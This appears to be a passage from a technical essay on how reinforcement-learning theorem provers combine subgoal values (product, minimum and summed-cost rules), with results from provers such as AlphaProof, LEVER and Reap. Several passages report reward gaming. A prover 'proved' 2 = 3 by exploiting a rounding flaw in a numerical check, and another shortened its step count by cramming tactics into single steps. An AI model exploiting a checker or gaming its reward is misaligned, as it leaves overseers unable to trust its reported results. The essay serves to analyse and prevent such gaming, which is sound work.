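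Under the product rule, a useful lemma can still raise a plan's value. Suppose a theorem takes twelve steps to prove directly, so the direct proof is worth 0.9¹² = 0.282. If the prover can instead state a lemma in one step, prove it in four, and use it to prove the theorem in five, that plan is worth 0.9 × 0.9⁴ × 0.9⁵ = 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349. In general, a lemma raises the value exactly when it saves more steps than it takes to state and prove.

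### What happens when values exceed one

The argument depends on the upper limit, because an obligation with a value above 1 would raise any product that included it.

How far V(t) must exceed 1 to raise the overall value depends on how the obligation arises. A tactic that the proof requires anyway may leave an extra side condition without adding a step. This multiplies the value by V(t), so it raises the value once V(t) exceeds 1. A separate detour multiplies the value by γV(t), so V(t) must exceed 1/γ, which is about 1.11 for γ = 0.9.

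If every V(s′) lies between 0 and 1, the right-hand side of the final equation lies between 0 and γ, so repeated updates keep the values between 0 and 1. If a learned model replaces the exact values, the designer has to keep its output in this range too.

Adding an explicit reward back can push values above one. If closing an obligation earns R = 1 in addition to the empty product, an obligation that takes one step is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, well above both thresholds. The three-step theorem is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.539, and each detour multiplies this value by 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71.

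| Plan | Product rule without rewards | Product rule with a reward of 1 per closed obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Prove the theorem directly | 0.729 | 1.539 |
| One detour, then the proof | 0.590 | 2.632 |
| Two detours, then the proof | 0.478 | 4.500 |
| Ten detours, then the proof | 0.089 | 329 |

With the reward, multiplication is far worse than addition. The value grows exponentially with the number of detours, whereas ten detours gave a return of 3.833 when the prover added up its discounted rewards.

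A smaller reward for closing an obligation can be safe. If the reward is r, a one-step obligation is worth r + γ, which stays within the bound as long as r is at most 1 − γ, or 0.1 in the example. This limit is the same for every theorem because a detour multiplies the theorem's value. When values were added instead, a reward of 0.1 was safe for a three-step theorem but too high for a thirty-step one.

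TacticZero guides its proof search with a product whose factors are not capped at 1. Its agent keeps several alternative sets of goals, and proving every goal in any one set would complete the proof. The agent scores each goal, adds up the scores in each set, and picks a set at random with probability proportional to e raised to that sum. This is the same as multiplying e^score over the goals in the set. The scores have no upper limit, and any positive score gives a factor above 1. A score of 0.5, for example, multiplies the set's odds against any other set by about 1.65. Wu and colleagues justify the sum by treating the goals as independent, but if the factors were probabilities of success, none could exceed 1.

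### Counting steps

For a prover with exact values, V(s) is γ raised to the number of steps in the shortest proof of s. Multiplying powers of γ adds their exponents, so the value of a set of obligations is γ raised to the total number of steps left. A logarithm turns the values back into step counts:

steps(P) = Σ log_γ V(s), summed over the obligations s in the proof state P.

The equation has no other solution between 0 and 1. To see why, let W(s) = log_γ V(s). The equation then makes W(s) equal to 1 plus the sum of W over the obligations that the best tactic leaves. Because no V exceeds 1, no W is negative, so each new obligation has a W at least 1 lower than its parent's. A finite W can fall by 1 only finitely many times, so following the best tactics ends in a complete proof of exactly W(s) steps. No proof can be shorter, because the best tactic is the one with the lowest total. An obligation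 without a proof has an infinite W and a value of 0.

The bound also matters when the only tactic for an obligation leaves two copies of it, so that the prover can never finish. The equation is then V = γV², which has two solutions, 0 and 1/γ. The correct value is 0, and the bound excludes 1/γ because it is greater than one.

The product rule also leaves the task unchanged, because a prover that receives 1 for a finished proof and nothing else has the same return, γ raised to the length of the proof. As with shaping, the benefit has to come from learning. A prover that closes the base case but fails on the recursive case still learns the value of the base case. If it were rewarded only for the finished theorem, it would learn nothing from that attempt.

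Sanchez-Stern and colleagues use this by training on the individual obligations within human proofs. Before reinforcement learning begins, the value model learns to predict γ raised to the number of tactics in the human proof of each obligation. When the prover later finds a shorter proof, its length replaces the old one in the exponent. If every tactic the system suggests for an obligation produces an error, the target is 0.

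QEDCartographer uses the values to decide which partial proof to extend next. A second model, trained on human proofs, suggests a few likely tactics for each state. The search uses A*, which extends the partial proof with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. A needless obligation that takes one step to create and one to close adds two steps to that total, so if the estimates are accurate, the search gets to a padded proof later than to the same proof without the padding.

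### Multiplying probabilities without a discount

Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, had earlier used a product in a prover for Lean and Metamath, two other systems for writing formal proofs. Here a goal's value is an estimate of the probability that the prover can solve it. A solved goal has the value 1, a goal on which every tactic has failed has the value 0, and a learned model called the critic estimates the rest. If a tactic leaves several subgoals, the value of the parent is

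v(g) = ∏ v(c), over the subgoals c that the tactic leaves.

Multiplying the values follows the ordinary rule for the probability that several independent events all happen. For simplicity, Lample and colleagues assume that subgoals are independent, although one can affect another.

The formula contains no discount, so the prover could add a thousand subgoals that are certain to succeed and the product would stay the same. For such subgoals, the rule therefore meets only the weaker guarantee. Any doubt about a subgoal lowers the product, and ten needless subgoals with a 95 percent chance of success each would cut it by 40 percent. The thresholds for a free side effect and for a separate detour also coincide, since 1/γ is 1 when γ is 1.

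The critic is a language model that chooses between two words, "provable" and "unprovable". Its estimate is the probability of "provable", so even a wrong estimate can't exceed the upper limit of 1.

Without a discount, the equation can have solutions other than the true probability of success. If the only tactic for a goal returns the same goal, the equation is V = V, and every number satisfies it, even though the true probability of a proof is 0. With a discount, the equation would be V = γV, and 0 would be the only solution.

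*Polynomial Time Algorithms for Branching Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis, 2012) studies equations of this form for a population in which each individual leaves a random set of offspring and a controller influences the odds. The highest achievable probability that the population dies out satisfies an equation with a product over the offspring. A proof search has the same structure, with obligations in place of individuals and a finished proof in place of extinction. Such equations can have several solutions, and the correct one is always the smallest. An undiscounted prover that starts with high estimates might therefore settle on values that are too high for goals that lead back to themselves.

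Lample and colleagues avoid circles by deleting any tactic that would create one during the search, at the risk of losing some valid proofs. For each proof attempt, their system also picks a "depth penalty" of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1 at random, which discounts the values unless it is 1.

The choice of training examples also guards against padding. After a successful search, the model that suggests tactics learns only from the smallest proof found. In one experiment on trigonometric and similar identities, the smallest proof was the one with the fewest steps, so a needless subgoal counted against a proof even where the value formula ignored it. The model proved 78.1 percent of the identities when it learned from the smallest proof of every solved goal, and 40.6 percent when it learned from all the proofs. Its first proofs could be very long. For sin(2π + x) = sin(x), the first proof had 353 steps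 and the best had 69.

In another experiment, Lample and colleagues replaced the critic's estimates with a fixed value of 0.5 for every open subgoal, so the product depended only on how many subgoals were open and halved with each one. The share of identities proved fell from 78.1 to 65.6 percent, and the share of Metamath test theorems proved fell from 57.4 to 52.2 percent. Estimating how hard each subgoal is clearly worked better than only counting subgoals. Both versions multiplied the subgoal values, so the experiment does not show whether another way of combining them would have done as well.

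Trivial subgoals did cause trouble in an early version of the identity-proving environment, which automatically closed statements without variables if a numerical check confirmed them. The model learned to prove that 2 = 3 by applying the exponential function to both sides twice, changing the sign of both, and applying the exponential once more. The computer rounded both results to 0, so the check accepted 0 = 0. Lample and colleagues responded by limiting the check to rational numbers, which the computer can compare exactly. Neither the product rule nor any other way of combining subgoal values could have fixed this, because they all rely on the environment to close only statements that are really proved.

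### What the tests measured

Sanchez-Stern and colleagues tested QEDCartographer on CoqGym, a collection of about 68,500 theorems from 124 Coq projects. It proved 21.4 percent of the theorems in the test projects, compared with 19.8 percent for Proverbot9001, the best earlier prover of its kind. When both had the same budget of 512 search steps, QEDCartographer proved 11 percent more theorems. Of the theorems that only one of the two proved, QEDCartographer proved 271 and Proverbot9001 proved 87.

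Provers have since far surpassed these results. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026), a general coding agent with no fixed procedure for choosing subgoals proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a demanding Coq library for reasoning about concurrent programs. In *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), a newer language-model prover proved 51 percent of 222 theorems, while Proverbot9001 proved 17 percent.

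On the 2,174 theorems that both QEDCartographer and Proverbot9001 proved within the same budget in the 2024 comparison, QEDCartographer's proofs were 26 percent shorter, averaging 5.86 tactics against 7.88, and took 27 percent fewer search steps to find. Part of the difference comes from the search method. Proverbot9001 follows the most likely tactic as deep as it can before turning back, and keeps the first proof it finds, while QEDCartographer uses A*, which is designed to favour short proofs. QEDCartographer proved 148 more theorems with A* than with a simpler method that always extends the partial proof with the best value and ignores the steps already taken, and the proofs found with A* were 13 percent shorter.

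The other experiments used theorems from CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. They separate the contributions of several parts of the system:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Best-first search guided by learned values, or by the probabilities of the suggested tactics | 22 percent more theorems with learned values |
| Always taking the top-ranked tactic, without backtracking | 97.6 percent of obligations proved with learned values, 92.8 percent with the tactic predictor's ranking |
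| A* search with or without training on individual obligations | 103 theorems with it, 99 without |
| Discount factor of 0.5 or 0.99 | 94 theorems and 7.2 tactics per proof with 0.5; 99 theorems and 8.5 tactics with 0.99 |

The first two rows show that the learned values improve the choice of what to try next. The second row covers only the 3,743 obligations that a perfect value model could have proved with the suggested tactics. Training on individual obligations is supposed to make learning easier, but the gain was small, at four theorems out of about 500. That comparison removed only the individual obligations from the training data, and both versions still multiplied values to combine them.

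Sanchez-Stern and colleagues tried four discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99 and found that the choice had no statistically significant effect on the number of theorems proved, the length of the proofs or the speed of the search. This may be because the step formula cancels out γ. An obligation five steps from completion has the value γ⁵, and the logarithm of that to base γ is 5 whatever γ is. In theory, the choice should therefore make no difference to A*, but it does affect how easily a neural network can learn the values. With γ = 0.5, an obligation ten steps from completion has a value of only about 0.001, while with γ = 0.99 the values of one-step and two-step obligations differ by only about 0.01.

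None of these experiments isolates the effect of multiplying the values. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues did not compare multiplying with adding or averaging them, and they did not count how often the prover opened obligations it didn't need. The shorter proofs are weak evidence that it opened fewer, since proofs can be long for other reasons. The claim that the rule gives no incentive to create trivial obligations rests on the derivation, which holds for exact values between 0 and 1.

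QEDCartographer also had little opportunity to earn reward from trivial subgoals. The model that suggested its tactics was trained on human proofs and chose each tactic's arguments from what was already in scope, so it would rarely have proposed 0 = 0 as a lemma. Even an additive rule might therefore have caused few problems. A direct test would need a prover that can state its own lemmas, and would compare the additive and multiplicative rules under the same search and training.

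## Scoring a plan by its hardest part or by its total cost

Some provers count steps instead of discounting values. An obligation is worth minus the number of steps it still needs, so a three-step theorem is worth −3. A tactic that leaves one obligation is worth −1 plus the value of that obligation. If a tactic leaves several, the designer can combine their values in two main ways. The *minimum rule* gives the set the value of its hardest member, and the *cost rule* gives it the sum of its members' values.

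### The same detour under both rules

Suppose the prover spends one step on creating a trivial obligation, which takes one more step to close. It now has two open obligations, worth −3 and −1. The minimum rule values this plan at

−1 + min(−3, −1) = −4,

and the cost rule at

−1 + (−3 − 1) = −5.

The direct proof is worth −3, so the detour is worth less under both rules. The sum counts both extra steps, while the minimum counts only the one that creates the obligation.

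A step that the proof needs anyway may also create the trivial obligation as a side effect. If the first of the three steps does this, the sum is −1 + (−2 − 1) = −4, but the minimum is −1 + min(−2, −1) = −3, the same as without the obligation. A thousand such obligations would still leave the minimum at −3. Under the minimum rule, padding therefore never raises the agent's score, but it doesn't always lower it.

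Under the minimum rule, even a detour that adds steps doesn't lower the score if it happens in an easy branch. In the induction example of Sanchez-Stern and colleagues, the base case needs one step and the recursive case five, so the theorem's value is −1 + min(−1, −5) = −6. If the prover wasted four more steps on the base case, the value would still be −6.

The minimum rule, however, needs no limit on the values, because adding a member to a set can't raise its minimum. The product rule fails once values exceed 1. The cost rule similarly needs costs that are never negative. If closing an obligation also earned a bonus of more than 1, a trivial obligation that came as a side effect would raise the total. With a bonus of more than 2, even creating one on purpose would raise it.

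Both rules also need a penalty for failure. If an agent loses 1 point per step and may stop at any time, its best choice is to stop immediately, for a return of 0, unless the penalty for leaving the theorem unproved exceeds the points it would lose by proving it.

### Provers that use the minimum

AlphaProof, a Lean prover from Google DeepMind, solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*). It searches a tree of possible tactics, guided by a learned model. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (Cosler, Cremers and colleagues, 2026) describes its reward as a penalty for each proof step. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, AlphaProof passes the value of the hardest part back up the tree, according to *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a reader's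 notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, one of the system's developers.

To compare tactics, the search converts these step counts back into numbers between 0 and 1. A goal with n steps left scores γ^(n−1), where the discount γ is 0.99 according to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues. A goal with five steps left therefore scores 0.96, and one with twenty steps left scores 0.83.

*REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the full rule for Reap, an open prover modelled on AlphaProof. Each tactic subtracts 1 from the value, and moving from a split goal to one of its parts subtracts nothing. The split goal takes the lowest value among its unresolved parts. Parts that the prover has already solved, or has not yet evaluated, count as 0.

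Suppose a goal splits into parts that need two, four and nine steps. Under the minimum, the split is worth −9, and it is still worth −9 after the prover closes the two easier parts. If the prover closes the nine-step part first, the value rises to −4. The minimum therefore doesn't reflect progress on the easier parts while the hardest one is open, whereas the product rises each time a part closes.

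Cosler and colleagues apply the minimum to security proofs. They trained an agent to choose proof steps in Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols such as those behind Wi-Fi and 5G. To prove a protocol secure, Tamarin assumes that an attack exists and splits this assumption into cases until each one ends in a contradiction. Each step carries a penalty of 1, plus extra penalties if it takes long to compute or increases the number of possible next moves. The value of a case split is the value of its hardest remaining case.

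This makes sense only if the proof needs every case. For some properties, Tamarin has to show that a certain run of the protocol exists. One successful case is then enough, so the easiest case should set the value. The agent can't tell in advance which situation it is in, so Cosler and colleagues treat every split as if all cases mattered. On SPDM, a protocol for authenticating hardware, the agent proved 7 of 18 such existence properties, while Tamarin's built-in heuristics proved 14 and 15. Cosler and colleagues attribute the agent's weakness here to deep searches and a lack of training examples, and suggest that passing values up differently might help.

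The agent's proofs were often much shorter than those of the built-in heuristics. For the Wi-Fi protocol WPA2, they averaged 35 steps against 904 on the properties that both could prove. They were also shorter than proofs found with heuristics that experts had written for WPA2, at 52 steps against 82. On the 5G authentication protocol, the experts' heuristics gave shorter proofs, at 73 steps against 119. Tamarin's own search always takes the top-ranked step and never compares alternatives, so much of the improvement may come simply from comparing alternatives.

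### Working on the hardest subgoal first

Besides valuing a split, a prover has to decide which part to work on next. According to Cosler and colleagues, AlphaProof prioritizes the hardest part. Reap does the same by reversing the score at split goals, so a part with n steps left scores 1 − 0.99^(n−1), which is 0.04 for five steps and 0.17 for twenty.

Aristotle, a prover from Harmonic, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. It picks the tactic with the most optimistic estimate and then the resulting subgoal with the most pessimistic one (Harmonic Team, *Aristotle*, 2025). This rule only sets the order of work, so a designer could combine it with a score based on a product or a sum. Harmonic also condenses each proof after the search and trains the model only on proofs that pass a filter for nontriviality, which may discourage padding.

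Starting with the hardest part saves work when that part may fail. Suppose a plan has five easy subgoals that take four steps each, and a hard one that takes ten steps to attempt and fails half the time. A prover that leaves the hard subgoal until last always takes 30 steps. One that starts with it takes 20 on average, because half the time it never attempts the easy ones. Trivial subgoals also come last, so an agent can't use them to put off the hard one.

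"Hardest" should then mean most likely to fail, which a step count does not measure. A twenty-step subgoal that is certain to succeed can wait until the prover has tried a two-step subgoal that may be false.

Cosler and colleagues decided against working on the hardest case first for Tamarin. Their agent learns from each finished subproof while the search is still running, and it would finish few of them if it always worked on the hardest case. AlphaProof learns only from problems it has solved completely, so it loses less by leaving easier cases for later. Starting with the hardest case would also waste effort on existence properties, where one successful case is enough.

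### Adding up the cost of every subgoal

Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LEVER*, use the cost rule in a Lean prover built around a language model. Their system, also called LEVER, keeps a graph of goals and of the decompositions that the model has proposed for them. A goal needs only one successful decomposition, while a decomposition needs all its subgoals. Costs pass up the graph in two ways:

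- A decomposition costs the sum of what its subgoals cost.
- A goal costs as much as its cheapest decomposition, including any charge for the decomposition itself.

The second line takes a minimum over alternative plans, whereas the minimum rule picks out the hardest part of a single plan. A false goal has infinite cost, which rules out every plan that needs it.

Jain and colleagues proved in Lean that if the estimates for open goals are exact and no cost is negative, the value at the top of the graph is the cost of the lowest-cost proof in it. Adding a trivial subgoal with a positive cost raises the cost of the decomposition.

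For example, LEVER estimated that a competition problem from 1972 would cost $0.72 to prove. The model's first decomposition had three subgoals with a total estimate of $1.54. LEVER asks for a new decomposition when the current one's total is more than 1.85 times its estimate for a fresh attempt, a margin that allows for noisy estimates. The limit here was $1.33, so LEVER dropped the first decomposition before working on any of its subgoals. The second had two subgoals with a total estimate of $0.91, and LEVER proved both. The minimum rule, unlike the sum, could not have rejected the first decomposition, because $0.72 is the highest estimate LEVER gives any single goal it treats as provable.

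Such rejections were rare, and the cost rule did not stop the model from proposing needless subgoals. Jain and colleagues found that the model split even simple problems too finely. They required direct proofs for goals five levels below the theorem and for goals with low estimates. They also prompted the model to make the hardest lemma it leaves open much easier than the goal. LEVER chooses among the model's proposals but does not train the model on their costs, so the model does not learn from those costs to propose better ones.

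The length of the finished proof and the money spent on the search need to be tracked separately. A proof's length is the sum of the lengths of its parts, so it can be added up through the graph. The money spent on the search also covers abandoned decompositions, which don't appear in the finished proof. If LEVER counted only the finished proof, it could try any number of useless lemmas without penalty.

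Counting past spending against a plan would cause a different error. Suppose LEVER has spent $0.60 on a decomposition that needs another $0.20, and a fresh one would cost $0.50. The first would cost more in total, $0.80, but finishing it costs $0.30 less than starting again. LEVER therefore counts past spending only towards the budget and minimises the remaining cost of the search. It can also add a weighted penalty for a property of the finished proof, such as its length.

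Another such property is the number of theorems a proof cites from outside its subject. At first, Jain and colleagues estimated this number as zero for every open goal. A fresh decomposition then always looked better than the current one, and the graphs grew huge. They replaced the zero with a constant estimate of four citations per goal.

The plain sum also overcounts lemmas that a proof uses more than once. If three subgoals need the same ten-step lemma, the sum counts 30 steps, although the prover has to prove the lemma only once. Counting each shared lemma once makes it NP-hard to find the plan with the lowest total, meaning that no efficient general method is known. LEVER instead counts a shared lemma only toward the goal that first introduced it.

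With a budget of $3 per problem, LEVER proved 96 percent of 80 university competition problems, at an average cost of $0.95. A strong agent that used the same language model in a single long conversation proved 80 percent, at $1.44. Jain and colleagues attribute the saving to shorter conversations, since LEVER's model read less than half as much text. The comparison shows an advantage of splitting problems, but it does not test how best to combine the costs of the parts.

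### Fewer but bigger steps

An agent penalized for each step can also reduce its penalty by putting more into each one. Wang and colleagues observed this in the last stage of Reap's training. On 151 problems that the prover could solve at every stage they compared, the average proof shrank from 11.2 steps to 5.2, while the average number of tactic names per step doubled from 1.4 to 2.8. Over the whole test, Lean ran 67 percent fewer steps, but total running time fell by only 25 percent.

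Some of the shortening was real. In one example, the later proof leaves out a long series of repeated simplifications. But the step penalty no longer matched the work, and a trivial lemma stated and proved within a larger step adds no penalty. This is the opposite of step inflation, and it affects both rules. Wang and colleagues suggest penalizing running time or the length of the generated text. LEVER already penalizes text, because it counts the price of each language model call, and the Tamarin agent receives an extra penalty for slow steps.

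### Choosing a rule

The minimum rule suits work that several provers can do at the same time. If each subgoal has its own prover, the proof is finished when the slowest prover finishes, and extra trivial subgoals cause no delay. The cost rule suits a single prover, or a designer who pays for every step. With a cost of 1 per step, it ranks plans exactly as the discounted product does.

The twelve-step theorem from the discussion of the product rule is worth −12 without a lemma. Suppose a useful lemma takes one step to state and four to prove, and the rest of the proof takes five. The sum rises to −10, and the minimum rises to −1 + min(−4, −5) = −6. If the lemma instead takes ten steps to prove and the rest of the proof also takes ten, the sum falls to −21, but the minimum is −11, still better than −12. This second plan finishes one step sooner than the original proof if two workers prove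 the parts in parallel, but it nearly doubles the work for a single worker.

The table compares all the rules on the three-step theorem with one separate detour, and on the twelve-step theorem with the useful lemma. The first three rows use γ = 0.9. The figures for the potential leave out the shaping rewards, which have the same total with or without the extra subgoal.

| Rule | Does padding pay? | Is it penalised? | Does a useful split pay? |
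|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 per closed obligation | Yes, 0.729 → 1.400 | No | Yes, 0.282 → 0.939, but useless splits pay too |
| Change in a potential | No | Yes, because the task reward comes later: 0.729 → 0.590 | Yes, 0.282 → 0.349 |
| Product | No | Yes, 0.729 → 0.590 | Yes, 0.282 → 0.349 |
| Minimum | No | Only sometimes: −3 → −4 here, but −3 → −3 for a side effect | Yes, −12 → −6, but some splits that add work pay too |
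| Summed cost | No | Yes, −3 → −5 | Yes, −12 → −10 |

Without discounting, the potential and the product would no longer penalise the detour, while the step costs still would.

If the values are probabilities of success instead of step counts, the minimum is usually too optimistic. If ten independent subgoals each have a 95 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is the product, about 60 percent, but the minimum is 95 percent. The minimum is correct if the easier subgoals always succeed whenever the hardest one does. The minimum and the product also agree when every subgoal is certain to succeed or certain to fail. Lample and colleagues compare proof search to a two-player game in which the prover picks the best tactic and must then deal with the worst of its subgoals, although their own prover multiplies the subgoals' probabilities.

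The experiments with Reap, LEVER and the Tamarin agent do not compare ways of combining subgoals, since each system used only one. Wang and colleagues did test the estimates that go into Reap's minimum, which are meant to identify the hardest part of a plan. Setting them all to zero made only a small difference. Reap solved 193 of 244 problems instead of 195, and on the problems that both versions solved, its proofs averaged 17.4 steps instead of 16.5.

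## Where the guarantees on subgoal values stop holding

Under the product, minimum and cost rules, an agent can't raise a plan's value by adding a needless subgoal, but it may still do so by replacing the hard part of the plan with something that looks easier. The rules also calculate a plan's value from the separate values of its parts, and the result can be wrong when the parts affect each other, share work or depend on chance. Finally, the rules rely on a proof assistant to determine which subgoals remain and when each is finished.

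### Swapping a hard subgoal for one that looks easy

Suppose a prover is working on the three-step theorem, whose value is 0.729, and one of its tactics would replace the theorem with a false obligation. That obligation can't be proved, so its true value is 0. But the learned model was trained on few obligations like it and estimates 0.9, the value of an obligation one step from completion. The product rule then values the tactic at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the prover ranks it above the real proof. Counting steps leads to the same mistake, because under both the minimum and the cost rule the tactic scores −1 − 1 = −2, which is higher than the real proof's −3.

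The upper limit of 1 gives no protection when the prover swaps the theorem for the false obligation. The swap removes the theorem's factor of 0.729, so the product rises if the false obligation's estimated value is higher than that. If the prover kept the theorem and added the false obligation, the extra factor could not raise the product, however wrong the estimate was.

Some additions also work like swaps. When a prover states and proves 0 = 0 in Lean, the theorem gains 0 = 0 as an assumption, so the model evaluates a slightly different text. If its estimate for the theorem rises from 0.70 to 0.90 as a result, the detour is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, which is more than 0.70. This couldn't happen with exact values, because the extra assumption makes the theorem no easier.

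Searching more widely makes such errors more likely to decide the outcome, because the prover picks the best of many estimates. Suppose the model gives 2 percent of false obligations a value of 0.9 and the rest a value near 0. A prover that compares six false obligations has an 11 percent chance of meeting at least one overestimate, and one that compares a hundred has an 87 percent chance. The highest estimate tends to be too high even if the model is right on average. If ten tactics are all worth 0.5, and each estimate is off by a random amount between −0.2 and 0.2, the highest of the ten averages 0.66. The update rule then uses this inflated estimate, multiplied by γ, as the training target for the parent obligation.

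Discounting corrects these values in the long run. Every tactic for an unprovable obligation must leave at least one unprovable obligation, since otherwise the prover could finish the proof. Let M be the highest value that the model gives to any unprovable obligation. One round of exact updates to all unprovable obligations lowers that maximum to γM or less. Starting from 0.9, it takes at most 21 rounds to fall below 0.1 with γ = 0.9, and 219 rounds with γ = 0.99. Without a discount, it may never fall. However, a neural network trains only on the obligations it meets, so it doesn't perform these full rounds.

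### Teaching a prover what it cannot prove

Sanchez-Stern and colleagues trained QEDCartographer by setting an obligation's value to 0 when every suggested tactic fails, but this misses many false obligations. The tactic `simpl` never produces an error, so an obligation never gets a zero this way if `simpl` is among the suggestions. The rule can also give a zero to a true obligation if the right tactic isn't suggested. That zero is still accurate for that prover, since it could not have found the proof anyway.

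Other provers treat failed attempts differently. Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof discards them and trains only on the proofs and disproofs it finds. A goal that it can neither prove nor disprove therefore adds nothing to its training. *Aristotle* reports that Harmonic's prover also trains its value function on goals near a successful proof if it has disproved them or failed to prove them after significant effort. This covers more dead ends, but some of the unproved goals may be true and merely hard.

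A disproof is more reliable than a failed proof attempt because it shows that the goal's value is 0, which rules out every plan that needs the goal. During training, AlphaProof is randomly assigned to prove or disprove each statement. Aristotle can try to prove the negation of any single goal during its search, and it decides how much effort to spend on doing so.

This helps much more on some problems than on others. Some problems at the 2024 Olympiad asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Google's language model Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It disproved 99 percent of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98 percent of those to problem 2, but only 7 percent of those to problem 6, the hardest of the competition. On a problem like problem 6, a failed disproof is very weak evidence that the statement is true.

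A prover may also swap a goal for the same goal in a slightly different form. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, describe an open Lean prover modelled on AlphaProof. The prover discards any tactic that leads back to a goal it is already trying to prove, ignoring differences in names, order and spacing when it compares goals. In a representative run, this check rejected 18 percent of otherwise valid tactics.

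The same prover shows that penalising needless steps doesn't stop a prover from taking them. Its reward is minus the depth of the proof tree, so every extra step in the longest branch lowers the reward by 1. Even so, a program that removes redundant steps could shorten 59 percent of the proofs that had more than one step. In one example it reduced a proof from 30 tactics to 3. The prover keeps only the simplified version for training.

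### Subgoals that depend on each other

Multiplying probabilities of success is correct only if the subgoals are independent. The table shows three cases in which each of two subgoals succeeds half the time.

| How the subgoals are related | True chance that both succeed | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Succeed or fail together | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Never both succeed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

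Two subgoals may succeed or fail together because both need a fact that the prover finds half the time. Other subgoals conflict because each requires a choice that rules out the other. Undervaluing a plan whose subgoals succeed together may make the prover miss a good proof. Overvaluing a plan whose subgoals conflict is worse, because it makes an impossible plan look better than one that works 20 percent of the time.

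The possible error shrinks when every subgoal is likely to succeed. If two subgoals each have a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that both succeed is between 80 and 90 percent, and multiplying their chances gives 81 percent. The possible error grows with the number of subgoals. With ten subgoals at 95 percent each, the chance that all succeed can be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent, and multiplying gives 60 percent.

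An agent still can't gain by adding subgoals, because requiring one more success can't raise either the true chance or the product. The danger is in comparing different plans, as with swaps.

In Lean, conflicts often come from *metavariables*, which are placeholders for values that the prover hasn't chosen yet. For instance, to prove 2 ≤ 5, the prover can use the rule that a ≤ m and m ≤ b together imply a ≤ b. This leaves the goals 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5, where ?m is the same unknown number in both. Choosing 3 makes both goals true.

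Applying the same rule to the false statement 5 ≤ 2 gives the goals 5 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 2. Each is easy on its own, since ?m = 5 solves the first and ?m = 2 solves the second. No number solves both, so the true value of the statement is 0. A prover that treated the goals as independent would give each a value of 0.9 and the false statement a value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The statement would also count as easy under the minimum and the cost rule.

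Tools for Lean avoid this by splitting a proof state only where its goals share no metavariable, as Lample and colleagues did for their prover in 2022. *LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025) describes a tool that keeps linked goals together until the prover has chosen a value for ?m, and then separates them. Once ?m = 3, for example, the goals 2 ≤ 3 and 3 ≤ 5 are independent. Aristotle uses a coarser rule and keeps all the goals that a step leaves together as one state if any of them contains a metavariable.

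The tool in *Pantograph* (2024) reports which goals are linked and applies any choice made in one to the others, but it leaves the user to decide how to search them. *Nazrin* (2026) suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the largest number of linked goals that a prover must consider at once. By that measure, finding a number x and proving that x − 2 = 0 counts as two, while proving two unrelated statements counts as one.

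After a sound split, solving one group of goals doesn't affect whether another is provable. That is enough for values that represent the length of the shortest proof, as in QEDCartographer, because the lengths add up whatever else the goals have in common. Probabilities of success require more than this, because two logically separate goals may both need the same unfamiliar technique, and a prover that fails on one will then probably fail on the other.

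### Lemmas used more than once

The rules that discourage trivial subgoals can also discourage useful ones when several branches of a proof need the same lemma. Suppose three branches each need the same five-step lemma, and the rest of the proof takes four steps. The whole proof takes 19 steps if each branch has its own copy of the lemma, and 9 if they share one. Suppose another proof doesn't use the lemma and takes 15 steps. When the cost rule is applied to a tree with three copies, it ranks the 15-step proof above the one that really needs only 9. So does the product, which with γ = 0.9 is 0.206 for the 15-step proof and 0.135 for the tree with three copies.

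The minimum rule avoids this error, because three equally long copies in parallel branches count as one. Hubert and colleagues chose it for AlphaProof for a different reason. They call the sum "a natural alternative", but found the minimum interesting because it encourages the agent to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

If the values are probabilities, repeated lemmas are an extreme case of dependence. A lemma that the prover proves half the time contributes 0.5³ = 0.125 to the product when it appears three times, even though the prover needs to prove it only once.

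Merging identical goals turns the search tree into a graph, so the prover proves the lemma only once. Aristotle merges goals that differ only superficially. But merging doesn't by itself correct the values, since a formula that adds or multiplies over the branches still counts the shared goal three times. LEVER avoids this by counting a shared lemma only for the goal that introduced it.

A prover can also state the lemma before the proof branches. Stating it takes one step, proving it takes five, and using it takes three if each branch needs one step to apply it. The proof then takes 13 steps, so even a tree rule ranks it above the 15-step alternative. But the prover must predict that it will need the lemma. Aristotle prompts a language model for an informal proof broken into lemmas and tries to prove those first, so that later steps can use them.

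*Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers* (Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato, 2026) shows how inefficient repeated work can make a prover that learns by imitation. It compares two students that learn from the same successful proofs, written out in full with every repetition. The flat student imitates individual steps and can't reuse a finished subproof. The hierarchical student infers which blocks repeat, learns to plan a graph of blocks, and proves each block once.

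For example, suppose a proof has a theorem at the top and ten levels of lemmas below it, and each block uses the one below it twice. Written out in full, the proof contains 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 blocks, of which only 11 are different. Sonoda and colleagues show that the flat student's chance of failure is at most the number of decisions in the proof times the chance that the right choice is missing from the student's shortlist at a typical decision. If each block takes one decision, and the right choice is missing once in 10,000 decisions, this bound is about 20 percent for the full proof. The hierarchical student's bound includes only 0.1 percent for proving the 11 different blocks, plus an amount for mistakes in planning the graph.

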